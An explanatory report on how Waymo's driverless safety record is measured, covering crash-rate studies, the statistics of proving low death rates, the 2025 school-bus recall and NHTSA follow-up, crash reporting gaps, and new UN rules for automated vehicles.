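*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the newest peer-reviewed comparison. It comes from Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles and divides crashes into 11 types. According to Human Progress, the study found 96% fewer intersection crashes with reported injuries than the human benchmark. The reductions were 92% for crashes with pedestrians and 82% for crashes with cyclists.

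The cyclist figure looks very different from the one in the IIHS study, but the two don't necessarily contradict each other, because the studies define a crash differently and the IIHS figure is based on three crashes. The studies agree on the overall direction, and a similar result from an independent group is stronger evidence than another study by Waymo. However, both studies depend on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies publish little or none, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

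Companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify, from the descriptions alone, whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. Of 512 crashes in which another part of the report named a police agency, the model labelled 237 as not reportable because the description never mentioned the police. The descriptions of 20 of 112 crashes with a deployed airbag omitted the airbag.

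The IIHS researchers took airbag data from the separate field, so that omission didn't affect them. They also found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, adding those crashes would raise the total from 64 to about 113. Waymo's rate would still be 44% below the human rate, so this weakness makes Waymo's advantage smaller but probably doesn't eliminate it.

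Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the IIHS study counts only collisions, which leaves out cars that pass school buses, park in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles. Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own analyses.

### How many miles show that deaths are rare

Deaths matter most, but they are too rare for a quick comparison. Suppose a fleet causes r deaths per mile on average and the deaths occur independently. The probability of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). If nobody has died, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

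e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 / 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. EVwire reported in 2026 that Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, the test would take about 69 weeks.

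The IIHS study found no deaths in Waymo's 50 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a one-in-three chance of none, so the absence of deaths was weak evidence that Waymo was safer than human drivers.

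A very good fleet can also fail the test. Cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.74, and the required distance to 435 million miles. The calculation is the same no matter who caused the death.

An engineer could notice a large rise in less serious crashes within weeks, because they happen much more often than fatal ones. At the human crash rates in the IIHS study, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 16 police-reported crashes and six injury crashes every week, but a fatal crash only every 11 weeks. Using less serious crashes to predict deaths requires the further assumption that both fall by a similar proportion.

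### Why software updates weaken the evidence

Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, but with many different versions of its software. Adding up those miles assumes that the versions are about equally safe. Koopman objects to this when discussing Waymo's school-bus violations. If the violations were new in autumn 2025, Waymo had earned its earlier record with different software, and that record didn't predict how the new version would behave around buses.

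Restarting the count with each version would leave too little data. A version that ran for seven weeks at 4 million miles a week would cover 28 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would be about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly ten times the human rate. Engineers would replace the version before the fleet had driven far enough to prove more.

Miles driven on older software are still somewhat useful. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers, so the advantage has lasted through years of updates. An engineer can reasonably expect the next version to have a similar average crash rate. But one behaviour can become much worse while the average hardly changes, as happened with the school buses.

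### The school-bus recall

Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After this change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

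Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in these cases, identified the cause and wrote a fix, which the company installed in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed recall 25E-084, covering 3,067 cars. It reported 12 citations and no collisions.

People outside the company also found cases. NHTSA opened its first investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in October because of media reports. Koopman explains that most of the known violations come from Austin because school buses there carry cameras that record passing vehicles. In Atlanta, somebody had to see the car and report it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, a difference that may be due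 to the cameras as much as the driving.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, although authorities in Texas had asked it to. The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 cars, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. In its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, though the total is not public.

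Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car receives a citation only if somebody records the violation and acts on it.

NHTSA's finding that most violations came after the fix is also hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the recall query. Most of the violations could therefore have come after the fix even if it greatly reduced the weekly rate. The figure shows that violations continued, but not how much the fix helped.

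### What the average crash rate hides

None of the violations in the recall report caused a collision, so they added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. Even if one had caused a car to hit a child beside a school bus, the problem wouldn't have been visible in the rate. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, a fleet has about 36 crashes in 28 million miles, and that number commonly varies by six in either direction by chance, so one more crash wouldn't stand out.

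Counting violations per mile isn't much better, because Waymo's cars spent nearly all their miles in Austin nowhere near a stopped school bus. They had driven 10.7 million miles there by the end of 2025, so 19 violations come to roughly one per half a million miles, which makes them sound rare.

The useful measure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had had. By the 3/n formula, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the software fails in no more than one encounter in 1,000. Bus cameras could help check the count, since they record the car whether or not its software detects a mistake.

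Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo may have been ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school-bus rules, whereas Waymo maintains that it was better from the start. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without published counts of encounters with school buses. Both sides could be right about different things, because a fleet that crashes much less often than people do can still be worse at one particular task.

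Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 involved similarly specific mistakes. According to one NHTSA (2026) notice, cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to another, cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. In both cases, Waymo restricted where or when its cars could operate while it developed a permanent remedy.

If a fleet has a low crash rate but a high rate of school-bus violations, a regulator has good reason to let it keep driving but keep it off certain streets when children are boarding. The public would lose little of the general safety benefit.

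### US crash reports and requests for information

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The reports can arrive quickly. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, NHTSA heard from the company the same day and received the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026).

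The order helps the agency look for defects, but it has large gaps. Companies don't have to report their mileage, and they often black out parts of their descriptions. The database doesn't distinguish between a remote person who was driving the car and one who was only giving advice. It covers only crashes, so a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone may never appear in it.

Even simple data fields can mislead. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the reporting company's car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Companies also tow automated cars that can't resume driving by themselves, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean those cars were damaged more badly. A regulator who treated every tow as a sign of a serious crash would overestimate the severity of these crashes.

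During an investigation, NHTSA can demand much more. In a December 2025 letter to Waymo, it asked about incidents that companies don't have to report as crashes. For each one, it requested video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it, and video of any remote assistance. It also required Waymo to show the car's planned path beside the paths the car had predicted for other road users, with their speeds.

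The letter asked for a brief explanation of the software's decision in each case. If the video and paths didn't make the behaviour "fully interpretable", Waymo had to add other information from perception or planning that had influenced the decision. Waymo could be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer properly. The request is a serious attempt to find the reasons for the software's decisions, but it relies on the company to choose and explain the relevant data.

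### Data recorders and the UN regulation

An event data recorder saves measurements such as speed and braking from the moments around a crash. Under UN guidance described in IGARR (2025), a data storage system for automated driving records when control passes between the software and the driver, so that an investigator can establish which of them was driving. This record could settle a dispute about legal responsibility without showing why the software made a particular turn.

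The rules for recorders are still incomplete. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that a UN working group agreed on definitions for detected objects in February 2026. The group postponed a decision on event data recorders in automated vehicles because the requirements might overlap with those for data storage systems for automated driving.

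On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists the two related texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the software must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, monitor their vehicles in use and equip them to store safety-relevant data.

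The central document is the manufacturer's safety case, which must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on this document and on monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. The law firm Sidley says the draft required manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and update their list of hazards with what they learn. Such a duty could cover a school-bus violation without a crash, so a regulator might learn of it before a journalist does.

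Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object. The UN received the final draft of the regulation on 28 July. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the starting date as January 2027. The United States takes part only in the agreement behind Global Technical Regulation No. 26, so American carmakers will have no new duties at home until US regulators write the rules into national law.

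### Reconstructing why the software acted

An investigator can learn different things from each kind of record.

| Record | What the investigator learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | How the car moved around the time of the crash | What the software detected and planned |
| Data storage for automated driving | Whether a person or the software was driving | Why the software chose its path |
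| US crash report | The company's account of the crash | Anything the company omitted or blacked out |
| Answers to an NHTSA request | Video, predicted paths, the planned path and the company's explanation | Whether that explanation is correct |
| Sensor recordings and the exact software version | Whether the software acts differently when the investigator changes the scene | How it behaves in scenes nobody tests |

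Most of these records describe what happened, and only the last lets an investigator test what caused it. But companies don't routinely give regulators their software in a form that anyone else can run. A logged sentence of reasoning couldn't replace runnable software, because the sentence may have had little influence on the car's path.

Waymo's account of the school-bus fault gives a cause. Its engineers had two advantages that an outside investigator might lack. They could see that violations had become more common after a particular release, so they knew where to look. They also had a readable intermediate conclusion from the software, that the car was blocking a priority vehicle, which a single end-to-end network might not have produced.

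NHTSA could check the explanation by having Waymo replay recorded bus encounters with the August release, the version before it, and a copy of the August release modified so that it never classifies the car as blocking the bus. If the car drives on only with the unmodified August release, the explanation is probably right for those encounters, but it may not cover later ones. In January 2026, a car passed a bus after a remote agent wrongly told it that there were no active signals, and correcting that classification would not have prevented this. In its recall query, NHTSA therefore has to find the causes of the later incidents as well as decide whether the original fix worked.
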